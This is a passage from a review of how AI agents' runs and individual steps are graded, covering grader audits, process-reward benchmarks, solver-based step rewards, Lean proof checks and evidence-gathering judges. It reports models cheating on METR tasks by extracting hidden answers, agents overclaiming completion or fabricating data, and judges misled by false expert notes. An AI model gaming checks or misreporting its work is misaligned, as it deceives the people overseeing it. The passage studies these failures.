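The audit covered only runs that the grader had rejected. Nobody reviewed the 192 runs it had accepted, so the audit gives no rate of false acceptance, and its corrections could only raise the scores. The reviewers could also see the grader's verdicts as they worked. Ambiguous cases went to a second reviewer, but Gan and colleagues do not report how often reviewers agreed.

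When a grader wrongly rejects a good run, the run gets the label 0 in training. The policy at least learns the right format if the answer's format was the only fault, but if the grader missed a real change to the site, training makes the correct actions less likely.

### Checks on other graders

A second audit found a similar error rate. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. For the 46 runs that people did not label, the audit used the label the models had agreed on.

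The graders wrongly rejected 16 of the 150 runs (10.7%). Another seven (4.7%) failed because the tasks were impossible; one asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. WorkArena, whose grader checks records in a business system, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite comes, had five in 23 runs. That is twice the rate Gan and colleagues found, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%.

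*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that scripts grade from the final state of the machine. Annotators reviewed every run the scripts had accepted and found no false acceptances. Among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The absence of false acceptances is good evidence that the scripts rarely pass a failed run by accident, but a policy trained on the scripts' grades might still learn to exploit them.

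Replacing a strict program with a language-model judge can reduce wrong rejections but increase false acceptances. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that one widely used judge accepted at least 45% of failed runs and another at least 22%. Their own judge, which compares the screenshots with each item of a rubric, accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs.

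In *Back to Basics* (2026), a person labelled 120 runs by web agents without seeing the verdicts of the two graders, a judge that reads screenshots and a set of programmed checks. The judge agreed with the person more closely (Cohen's kappa 0.84) than the checks did (0.77). The sample deliberately included many runs on which the graders disagreed, so neither figure represents agreement on typical runs.

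### Broken tasks and cheating

Coding benchmarks grade an agent by running tests on its code, and these tests can be faulty even though they seem more objective than matching an answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned, and some descriptions were misleading. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

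Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. It could have guessed an unstated requirement, for example, or submitted an incomplete fix that the tests were too weak to catch. Broken tasks can therefore lead a grader to accept wrong solutions as well as reject correct ones.

Even when the tests work as intended, someone has to decide whether cheating counts as success. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. On some tasks, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected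 answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The figures depend on how much of the cheating its reviewers detected and how they scored it.

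### Measuring progress by subgoals

An outcome label gives an agent that never found the right page the same 0 as one that did nearly everything. Gan and colleagues therefore also measured how far each failed run got. They split every task into subgoals that a reviewer can check and recorded which of them held after each step. For a task with $m$ subgoals, let $z_k(t)$ be 1 if the record confirms subgoal $k$ after step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Progress and its change are

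$$P(t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k(t), \qquad \Delta(t)=P(t)-P(t-1).$$

If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the subgoal counts as unmet. The change is negative when the agent undoes something it had achieved, for instance by overwriting a correct entry.

The appointment task has two natural subgoals. The calendar must show 14 May, and the customer must have an email giving that date. The last column shows what progress would be if a reviewer believed the agent's narration.

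| Step | Calendar confirmed | Email confirmed | Progress | Change | Progress if the narration were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opens calendar) | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (sets 15 May) | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 (emails "14 May") | No | Yes | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 4 (stops) | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The measure correctly gives no credit for the calendar, but it labels the steps poorly here. The wrong date gets the same 0 as the necessary step before it, because there was no earlier progress to lose. The only step that earns credit is the email that misinforms the customer. Changing the second subgoal to "the customer has an email giving the date in the calendar" would remove that credit, so the result depends on how carefully someone words the subgoals.

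Gan and colleagues fill part of this gap with a second label, the first consequential error, which is the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing within its budget. In the appointment run, that would be step 2. The most common error in the 102 real failures of the best setting was scrolling up and down without learning anything new, with 32 cases. In another 13, the agent answered before it had the evidence it needed.

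Reviewers used the agent's notes only to identify its current subgoal and to find evidence, because the agent could overestimate its progress. It claimed 100% completion in seven of the 102 failed runs. Reviewers could analyse 40 failures in which the agent had used up its budget. Confirmed progress in those runs never reached 100%, and its peak averaged 56.2%. The paper does not report how many of the seven runs were among the 40, so these figures do not show that all seven claims were false.

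In their audit, Gan and colleagues report that the first two actions brought the largest gains, averaging 23.6 and 19.0 percentage points, and that later actions added much less. These figures are the agent's own estimates rather than measures of confirmed subgoals, so the pattern may partly reflect overestimates early in a run.

### AgentProcessBench

Whereas the subgoal measure tracks the state of the task, AgentProcessBench, the benchmark on which TIPS improved only modestly, asks people to judge the steps themselves. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks and had people label all 8,509 steps. An annotator sees the whole run, including tool calls and responses, together with the official solution and suggested labels from three language models. Each step gets one of three labels:

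- **+1** if it is correct and advances the task, which includes finding and fixing an earlier error.
- **0** if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be down.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's response, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action unchanged.

The 0 label lets annotators avoid penalizing exploration. An agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things, and with only two labels, annotators would have to call a fruitless search either good or bad.

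A second rule also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong one, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. The appointment run then scores +1, −1, −1, −1. The email now loses credit because it relies on the wrong date. If the agent had reopened the calendar and corrected the date before sending the email, the correction and the email would both have received +1.

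Under this rule, an agent that keeps working after a mistake collects more −1 labels than one that stops. The smallest of the five models succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its tendency to stop early on hard tasks. Averaging these labels into a reward could therefore encourage agents to stop early, as using the lowest step score does. Fan and colleagues also report first-error accuracy to avoid this problem when they compare models as labellers.

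Two annotators labelled each run independently, agreeing on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767), and then settled their differences by discussion. Both had seen the same suggestions from the three models, which may have made their labels more alike. Fan and colleagues point out that the final labels matched each model on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the annotators did not just copy the suggestions. Labelling some runs without the suggestions would show whether they had a smaller effect.

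Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as labellers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. Confusion matrices for two of the strongest models show that both gave +1 too often and had particular trouble with neutral steps. Some of the disagreement with human labels may come from the information available to the models rather than their judgment, because the annotators could read the official solution, while the models' instructions mention only the run and the tool definitions.

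One customer service run shows how models can mislabel an agent's steps. A customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member, and the agent offers her a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" without checking. It then looks up her account, finds that she is a regular member, and asks for proof. The annotators gave −1 to the offer and +1 to everything else. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave +1 to every step. GPT-5.2 flagged the unsupported offer but also marked three later steps as wrong.

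Fan and colleagues call GPT-5.2's reasoning about the later steps a hallucination, but one of the model's objections seems fair. When the agent asked for proof, it also told the customer that policy allowed a $50 certificate, although it had not established that she was eligible. Some of what the benchmark counts as model error may be reasonable disagreement.

Imperfect labels can still help choose between runs. On GAIA's web research tasks, Fan and colleagues had five models pick the best of eight runs. All five models chose better when they used their step labels to pick among the runs they had judged successful, instead of taking the first such run. The largest gain was from 35.9% to 50.9%, and the smallest was about two points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the gains ranged from one task to eight.

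### OSWorld-Pro

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, combine subgoals with labels for single steps. Their 305 tasks take place on Linux desktops and have an average of nine subgoals each, such as creating a spreadsheet, adding totals, and copying a chart into a presentation. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. For each step, annotators see a screenshot with the action drawn on it, the agent's reasoning, and its description of the action. They answer four questions in order:

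1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Can the agent achieve that subgoal in this environment?
3. Did this step observably advance it?
4. Did this step complete it for the first time?

If the answer to the second question is no, the third and fourth must also be no. Exploration has no label of its own, so a fruitless search counts as no progress. When an agent checks its own work, that usually counts as no progress too, unless the check reveals something that changes what the agent should do next.

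These questions include no label for errors and no rule for carrying an error forward to later steps. In the appointment run, opening the calendar would count as progress, and the email would count as both advancing and completing its subgoal, even though it gives the customer a date that is not in the calendar. Wang and colleagues exclude tasks whose subgoals do not depend on one another, but the step labels alone do not establish that an earlier subgoal was completed.

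A second person, the reviewer, labelled each run before seeing the annotator's work. The table compares the agreement between the two with the performance of GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model tested as a judge. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question | Agreement between people (kappa) | Human reviewer, macro-F1 | GPT-5.6-Sol, macro-F1 |
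|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Achievable | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Advanced | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

People agreed more closely here than on AgentProcessBench, probably because the questions are narrower. Wang and colleagues also dropped every task with an unclear goal. The paper doesn't make clear whether agreement was measured after annotators had revised their labels in response to the reviewer's feedback. If it was, the figures may be slightly too high.

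GPT-5.6-Sol nearly matched people at recognizing a completed subgoal but did much worse at judging whether a subgoal was achievable. Its score of 61.9 on achievability is weak, given that a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 46. That baseline is high because annotators answered "yes" about 85% of the time. The model called a subgoal unachievable at 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for people. Turning reasoning off raised its rate to 9.7%, so reasoning made it more likely to call subgoals achievable.

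The agent's narration may have contributed to the judge's optimism. The judge reads the agent's reasoning at every step, and an agent that keeps trying presumably writes as if it could succeed. Wang and colleagues do not report running the test without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning misleads the judge.

### The cost of labels and the limits of a recording

The OSWorld-Pro labels took more than 5,000 hours of work, or about 18 minutes per step. An annotator spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task. Human labels that take this much work are practical for testing a judge or a PRM, but not for scoring the many thousands of runs in reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled all 305 tasks for about $250.

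More time would not settle every disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues accept that if an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the step made progress. Setting the appointment to 15 May raises the same problem, because the agent opened the right field but typed the wrong value. Averaging the annotators' answers would hide that they meant different things by progress.

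Rosset and colleagues avoid one such conflict by scoring each run once for the agent's conduct and once for the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password gets full marks for conduct and a 0 for outcome. A single label would either penalize the agent for something outside its control or count a purchase that never happened.

Some facts are missing from the recording. Dong and colleagues could not judge five of their 150 runs because the published evidence was insufficient. A screenshot of the calendar before the agent presses "save" does not show whether the change took effect, and no screenshot shows whether the customer read the email.

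Recordings are weakest as evidence of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. When an agent gives up looking for a menu option, the annotator has to decide whether the option exists, but the screenshots show only the menus the agent opened. Someone with access to the same machine could open the remaining menus to check.

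## Programs that check each action

In a puzzle such as Sudoku, a short program can work out the right move from any position. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, use such programs to score every action during training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method, VPR, went from solving no Sudoku puzzles to solving 80.6%, compared with 29.0% for a model trained on final results alone. Steps on a real desktop are harder to check, because a person may have to open several menus to find out whether a step was right.

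### Turning a solver into a step checker

A solver normally produces its own solution and has no score for anyone else's move. VPR runs the solver from the state the agent has reached and collects every action that the solver ranks equally best. If $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is that set in state $s$, the reward for action $a$ is

$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } a \text{ is in } \mathcal{A}(s),\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is legal but not in } \mathcal{A}(s),\\ -1 & \text{if } a \text{ is illegal or unreadable.}\end{cases}$$

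The Sudoku solver fills forced cells first, and if there are none, it fills the cells with the fewest possible digits. Sudoku also has a stricter rule for mistakes, because a wrong digit scores −1 even if it does not yet clash with another. The paper's sample puzzle begins with these three rows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | | | 9 | 5 | | 2 | | 1 |
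| **Row 2** | | | | 3 | 6 | | | | |
| **Row 3** | | 6 | | | 8 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The cell in row 1, column 6 must be 7 because its row and 3×3 box already contain every other digit. An agent that writes "1 6 7" (row, column, digit) gets +1, and one that writes "1 6 2" gets −1.

The action "1 8 6" is also correct, since column 8 is the only place left for a 6 in row 1. But the rows shown would also allow a 7 or an 8 in that cell. If the lower rows do not rule those out, and the solver counts a cell as forced only when a single digit fits it, this move scores 0. A correct move can therefore score lower just because the solver works in a different order.

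A program that checks each action needs a state it can read, a rule for equally good actions, and a solver that works from any state the agent might reach. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the solver searches for the shortest solutions and gives +1 to the first move of each, so equally short routes score the same. The scoring fails if the agent makes the puzzle unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner, because no solution then exists. The push is legal and scores 0, the same as a harmless detour.

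The program can check actions without access to the full state. In Minesweeper, it uses only the information available to the agent to calculate how likely each cell is to hold a mine. This is practical on the small boards in these tests, where five mines can be arranged on 25 cells in only 53,130 ways. When no safe move exists, the lowest-risk guess scores +1 even if it hits a mine, whereas an outcome label would penalize the agent for bad luck.

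### From action scores to training

At each state, the model writes four responses, and the checker scores the action in each. The software carries out one of the highest-scoring actions, chosen at random, but the update uses all four responses. A response's advantage is its score minus the average of the four, rescaled across the batch. Suppose two responses choose "1 6 7" and score 1, one chooses "1 8 6" and scores 0, and one chooses "1 6 2" and scores −1. The average is 0.25, so the advantages before rescaling are 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. Training therefore makes "1 8 6" less likely, even though its 6 is correct.

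Later scores do not count toward earlier actions, which meets the condition in Uesato and colleagues' argument about tampering. Any planning ahead has to come from the solver.

### Comparison with final results and replays

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each game with three kinds of reward. One was the final result, used with GRPO. Another came from *VinePPO* (2024), which had beaten PPO on mathematics. PPO trains a network to predict success, and VinePPO replaces that network with estimates from replays, in this case three from each state.

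| Reward | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Final result (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Replays (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Solver (VPR) | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

Replays probably did badly because the model rarely succeeded. If it solves the puzzle from some state only once in a hundred tries, all three replays fail 97% of the time, and the state looks hopeless. A solver can recognize a good move even if the agent never finishes the puzzle. Solvers are also fast, and the slowest of the three solvers takes about a tenth of a second per step.

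The comparison is not entirely even, because the methods used different total amounts of computing and VPR had access to a solver program that could already play. A fairer baseline would train the model to imitate the solver's moves, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this. They show that, under simplified conditions, their update initially points in the same direction as training the model to imitate whichever of its own actions the solver approves.

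Inaccurate scores lowered the success rate in Sokoban. Swapping the +1 and 0 scores on 20% of the legal actions cut it from 28.4% to 14.6%, and swapping them on 40% cut it to 16.8%. The slight rise from 14.6% to 16.8% is probably chance, since each figure comes from one trained model.

### Transfer to tasks without a solver

A developer who already has a Sudoku solver has little use for a model that plays Sudoku, so the method's value depends on whether the skill transfers to other tasks. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an earlier version of the model, on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus the three games.

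| Training | Seven reasoning benchmarks, average | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, score | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 49.3 | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics, and games with final results | 51.3 | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics, and games with VPR | 52.8 | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

VPR had the best averages, but most of its gain in general reasoning came from mathematics. Its higher WebShop score reflects partial credit, and the model completed only about seven of the 500 shopping tasks. These results are weak evidence that practice on puzzles makes a model a capable agent.

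In a second test, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, replaced the solver. It suggested three actions at every state while Qwen3-8B trained on airline and retail customer service tasks from τ²-Bench. A tool call scored +1 if it exactly matched a suggestion, and another model judged whether messages to the customer matched. Qwen3-8B's success rate on held-out airline tasks was 46.4%, compared with 34.8% when it was trained on final results. On retail tasks, it was 55.3%, compared with 43.4%.

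These are large gains on the kind of work agents do. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash could see the evaluation criteria and the reference solution for each training task, so it supplied far more information than a final result does. On telecom tasks, which were not used in training, the VPR model succeeded slightly more often than the untrained model but was less likely to succeed on all three attempts.

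### Right actions with wrong reasons

VPR's checker never reads the agent's reasoning. In the Sudoku example, an agent could write "row 1 already has a 3, so this cell must be 7" and still get +1, although row 1 has no 3. The update then makes the whole response more likely, including the false sentence.

Even a perfect action checker grades only the outcome of each turn, because the action is that turn's final answer. Training therefore favours sound reasoning only if such reasoning leads to the right move more often than unsound reasoning does. The effect may be strong for difficult moves and weak for moves the model can spot without working them out. Yuan and colleagues show one Minesweeper response in which the trained model correctly combines neighbouring clues to find a safe cell, but they do not measure how often its reasoning is right.

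Evidence from logic puzzles suggests that the gap between right answers and valid reasoning can be wide. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards based on its final answers and output format. Its share of right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.3%. But according to a language-model judge, only 22.0% of responses had both a right answer and valid reasoning, so about three-quarters of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. The gap may be smaller for a single game move, which usually takes fewer steps to work out.

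### Checking the reasoning by formal proof

To reward the reasoning itself, a program has to be able to check it. Proof assistants such as Lean do this for mathematics written in a formal language, accepting a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *Safe* (2025) turns a step of ordinary mathematics into a Lean statement by using the line before it as the premise and the new line as the goal. For example, "x is greater than 3, so x² is greater than 9" becomes a small theorem about a real number $x$:

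$$x > 3 \;\Rightarrow\; x^2 > 9.$$

The simplest case is a model that writes its whole proof in Lean, so no step needs translating. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gave every step of a completed proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error scored −0.05, and the error and everything after it scored −0.1. Valid steps in failed proofs get a small penalty because a step can follow logically without bringing the proof closer to completion.

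Training a model called STP-Lean on both step scores and final results modestly raised the share of competition problems it solved, from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem. Training on final results alone produced about half that gain, and training on step scores alone produced almost none. On a second set of problems, the combination made no difference.

Chen and colleagues had much larger gains on logic puzzles. Their model writes each step in English, then gives the step's conclusion in formal notation and lists the earlier steps it depends on. A prover checks whether the conclusion follows. A right answer earns 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise. The share of responses with both valid reasoning and a right answer rose from 22.0% to 76.1%, while the share with a right answer rose slightly, to 93.0%. These puzzles came with formal versions of their premises, which most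 problems lack.

*LeanPRM* uses formal proof to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. A model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Lean then checks the formal steps, and each English step gets the same label as its formal version. Every step after the first failure is labelled incorrect. This method labelled 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

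A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. On proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the other verifier and 50% for guessing. On ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 and the other verifier scored 83.0, perhaps because it learned to reject true but unjustified steps, which that benchmark often allows. When choosing among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly above the 32.4% for a random choice.

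### When the translation says something else

Lean can verify a proof of the statement it receives, but not that the statement matches the original step. For example, the step "$x^2$ is greater than 9, so $x$ is greater than 3" is false because it fails when $x$ is −4. If the translation makes $x$ a natural number, the step becomes true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations of 227 university-level theorem statements into Lean go wrong. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198 of them, but two judge models rejected 67 of those as unfaithful. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections, so at least 27% of the valid translations differed in meaning from the original.

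Newer models do much better. Other models reviewed the 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. But translating whole theorems is a different task from translating single steps, and these figures do not show how often step labels are wrong.

Translation can also make a sound step fail. *LeanPRM* uses a second model to separate mathematical errors from problems with the Lean code, and it discards proofs that fail only because of the code. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 examined 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. If its judgments are right, the labels for correct proofs are much more reliable than those for errors.

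The risk is greater when the model being trained writes its own translations, because it then writes the statements that the independent prover checks. Chen and colleagues' model gets the full reward if its answer is right and the prover accepts its formal conclusions, so it could learn to write formal conclusions that are easier to prove than its English ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal conclusions may not cover all of the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect without training. Their agent could revise its translations using Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional valid translations this produced failed the test of meaning.

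### Checks in ordinary agent work

Office software already has some checks that could label steps. One is a database constraint, a rule that the database enforces on every change, such as requiring each appointment to have a customer. A program can also compare the state before and after an action with what the task requires. The next table applies both checks and an invented solver to the appointment run. The solver always corrects the calendar before sending the email.

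| Step | Solver's score | Database constraints | Comparison with the required state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opens calendar) | +1 | Nothing to check | Nothing changed |
| 2 (sets 15 May) | 0 | Pass | Wrong date |
| 3 (emails "14 May") | 0 | Pass | Email matches, calendar still wrong |
| 4 (stops) | 0 | Nothing to check | Calendar still wrong |

The constraints only catch impossible entries, and 15 May is a valid date, so they miss the mistake. The state comparison finds the error, and it would also show if the agent had deleted someone else's appointment. But it can't evaluate steps that only read information, and somebody has to specify the required state for each task. The solver's score for the email depends on the rule for ties. If the developer lets the agent do the two jobs in either order, the email scores +1 even though the calendar is wrong when the agent sends it.

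For coding agents, a program can run the tests after every edit and score the change in the share that pass. An edit that raises the number of passing tests from six out of ten to eight scores +0.2. As with RePro's progress term, an agent gains nothing overall by breaking the code and repairing it. The scores can still penalize good work. For example, when an agent renames a function, tests can fail until it updates the rest of the program. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, or it could raise its score by deleting the ones that fail. The tests can also be faulty, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

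Of these checks, exact matching of tool calls on τ²-Bench has the most direct evidence for its use as a training reward, although a language model supplied the actions to match. *LeanPRM* suggests getting step labels from test suites for code and from simulators for science, but does not try either.

These programs cannot score a step when nobody can specify the right action or result in advance, or when the program cannot read the result. Such tasks include advising a customer on which contract suits her and summarizing a dispute fairly. When an agent writes a research report, a program can confirm that the agent opened a source and quoted it exactly, but it usually cannot determine whether the quotation supports the agent's claim.

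## Judges that gather their own evidence

When nobody can write a program to score a task, a language-model judge can gather its own evidence by opening files, querying databases or searching the web. This gives it facts that the agent's account may omit or misstate. But a judge can find the right facts and still give the wrong verdict. In one experiment, a false note about the result led four models that could gather evidence this way to reverse between 11% and 38% of their correct verdicts.

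### From reading to checking

An ordinary judge reads what it receives and answers. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as $\hat y = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the run or answer under review, $C$ is supporting material such as a rubric, and $\hat y$ is the verdict. If neither $x$ nor $C$ includes the final state of the calendar, the judge has to guess it. An active judge can check first:

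$$k_0=\{x,C\},\qquad c_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid k_t),\qquad k_{t+1}=k_t\cup\{(c_t,e_t)\},\qquad \hat y=g(k_T).$$

The judge starts with only $x$ and $C$. At each turn, its strategy $\pi$ picks a check $c_t$ based on the information it has so far, $k_t$. The check returns evidence $e_t$, which the judge adds to $k_t$. After the last check, it gives its verdict.

For the appointment run, the judge could list what the task requires, choose a probe for each requirement, collect the results and then decide.

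| Requirement | Probe | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appointment is on 14 May | Query the calendar | 15 May | Not met |
| The customer has the correct date | Read the sent email | "14 May", which conflicts with the calendar | Not met |
| Other appointments are unchanged | Compare the calendar with a backup | No other changes | Met |

The judge can fail the run on the calendar query alone, whatever the agent wrote. The query does not show which step went wrong, because a colleague could have moved the appointment afterwards. To identify the step, the judge needs the action log, which shows that the command in step 2 set the date to 15 May.

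Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the previous result. These adaptive judges also have to decide when to stop. You et al. describe systems that stop when several judges agree or when a verdict no longer changes, but note that neither is a calibrated measure of confidence.

### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether gathering evidence keeps a judge from being swayed by someone else's opinion. Each judge received the full run and tools for inspecting the result. The roughly 980 runs came from five sets of tasks covering databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software repairs. Every task had a separate verifier, so the researchers knew the right verdicts.

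Each model judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged each run three more times with instructions that included a claim, given without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite result. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
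|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, but it was also the most easily misled when given one. Its accuracy would have fallen to 47.0% if it had received only the false notes.

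In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, checked the required fields and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. When given a note that the run had failed, it made much the same checks and again found that the migration had succeeded, but it failed the run with a confidence of 0.7. It wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It listed the expert's opinion as evidence, while noting that the database contradicted it.

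Brown and colleagues call this over-trust, and it accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. In other cases, the judge invented a reason to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run, claiming the agent had worked in the wrong directory. The judge's own command had shown that the directory was correct.

A note can also make a judge stop looking too soon. An agent that had to analyse a company database of about 300,000 people instead made up a table of 12 employees. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25% complete. With a note claiming success, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and scored the work 95% complete.

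A panel of three models sorted the reversals into these types, with Opus 4.7 breaking ties. Because Opus helped classify its own mistakes, the share of each type is less certain than the number of reversed verdicts.

### When deferring is reasonable

Following an expert can be reasonable. The judge could not have known that the note was false, and an actual expert might know something the judge cannot find with its tools. If experts are right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of their verdict are 19 to 1. The odds for a judge that is right 76% of the time are only about 3 to 1, so it should usually defer.

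The migration case is different because the judge had checked the requirements directly. If its confidence of 0.99 was justified, the odds of success were 99 to 1. An independent expert opinion that the run had failed would divide those odds by 19, leaving about 5 to 1, so the judge should still have passed the run. Brown and colleagues' experiment shows that judges do not reliably give strong evidence more weight than an unsupported opinion, but the reversal rates alone do not show how often deferring was unreasonable.

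The Claude judges were slightly more likely to reverse their verdicts in longer investigations (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). This does not show that checking caused the reversals, because a conflict between the note and the evidence may lead a judge both to keep checking and to change its verdict. The two open models reversed their verdicts less often in longer investigations.

A single instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, pooled across the five sets of tasks, but also cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. The instruction still looks worthwhile, although Brown and colleagues stress the lost corrections. If about 75% of initial verdicts are correct, it would save about ten correct verdicts per 100 runs and lose four or five corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it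 may work less well against other kinds of influence.

An opinion inserted among the agent's own turns had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. That is still enough to matter, because agents often judge their own work as they narrate it, as in "Done. The appointment is on 14 May". Park and Choi had concluded that an evaluator's access to the world matters more than its quality. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the judge must also give more weight to what it finds than to what others tell it.

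### What the agent itself had seen

A judge can also check whether the agent had evidence for its answer. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to justify an answer. A judge then checked whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the required facts, and whether those facts supported the answer's main claims.

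On the 70 English tasks, Google's Gemini agent appeared to succeed on 61. It had seen the required evidence in 49 of those, and its claims were fully supported in 39. Its success rate was 87.1% by the usual standard and 55.7% by the strictest one. In another run, an unnamed agent described the website WebMD's coverage of burnout, although it had seen only loosely related search results.

An unsupported answer can still be correct and receive a good outcome label, but an agent that learned to guess would fail when prices or opening hours changed.

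The judge in EVIDENT works from saved screenshots instead of visiting the websites itself. It writes down what each screenshot shows, matches these notes to the answer's claims, and then decides whether they support the claims. Its verdicts agreed with people's in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when it judged directly from the images. However, the judge cannot use details it leaves out of its notes. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge had not recorded the relevant details and so could not verify the claim.

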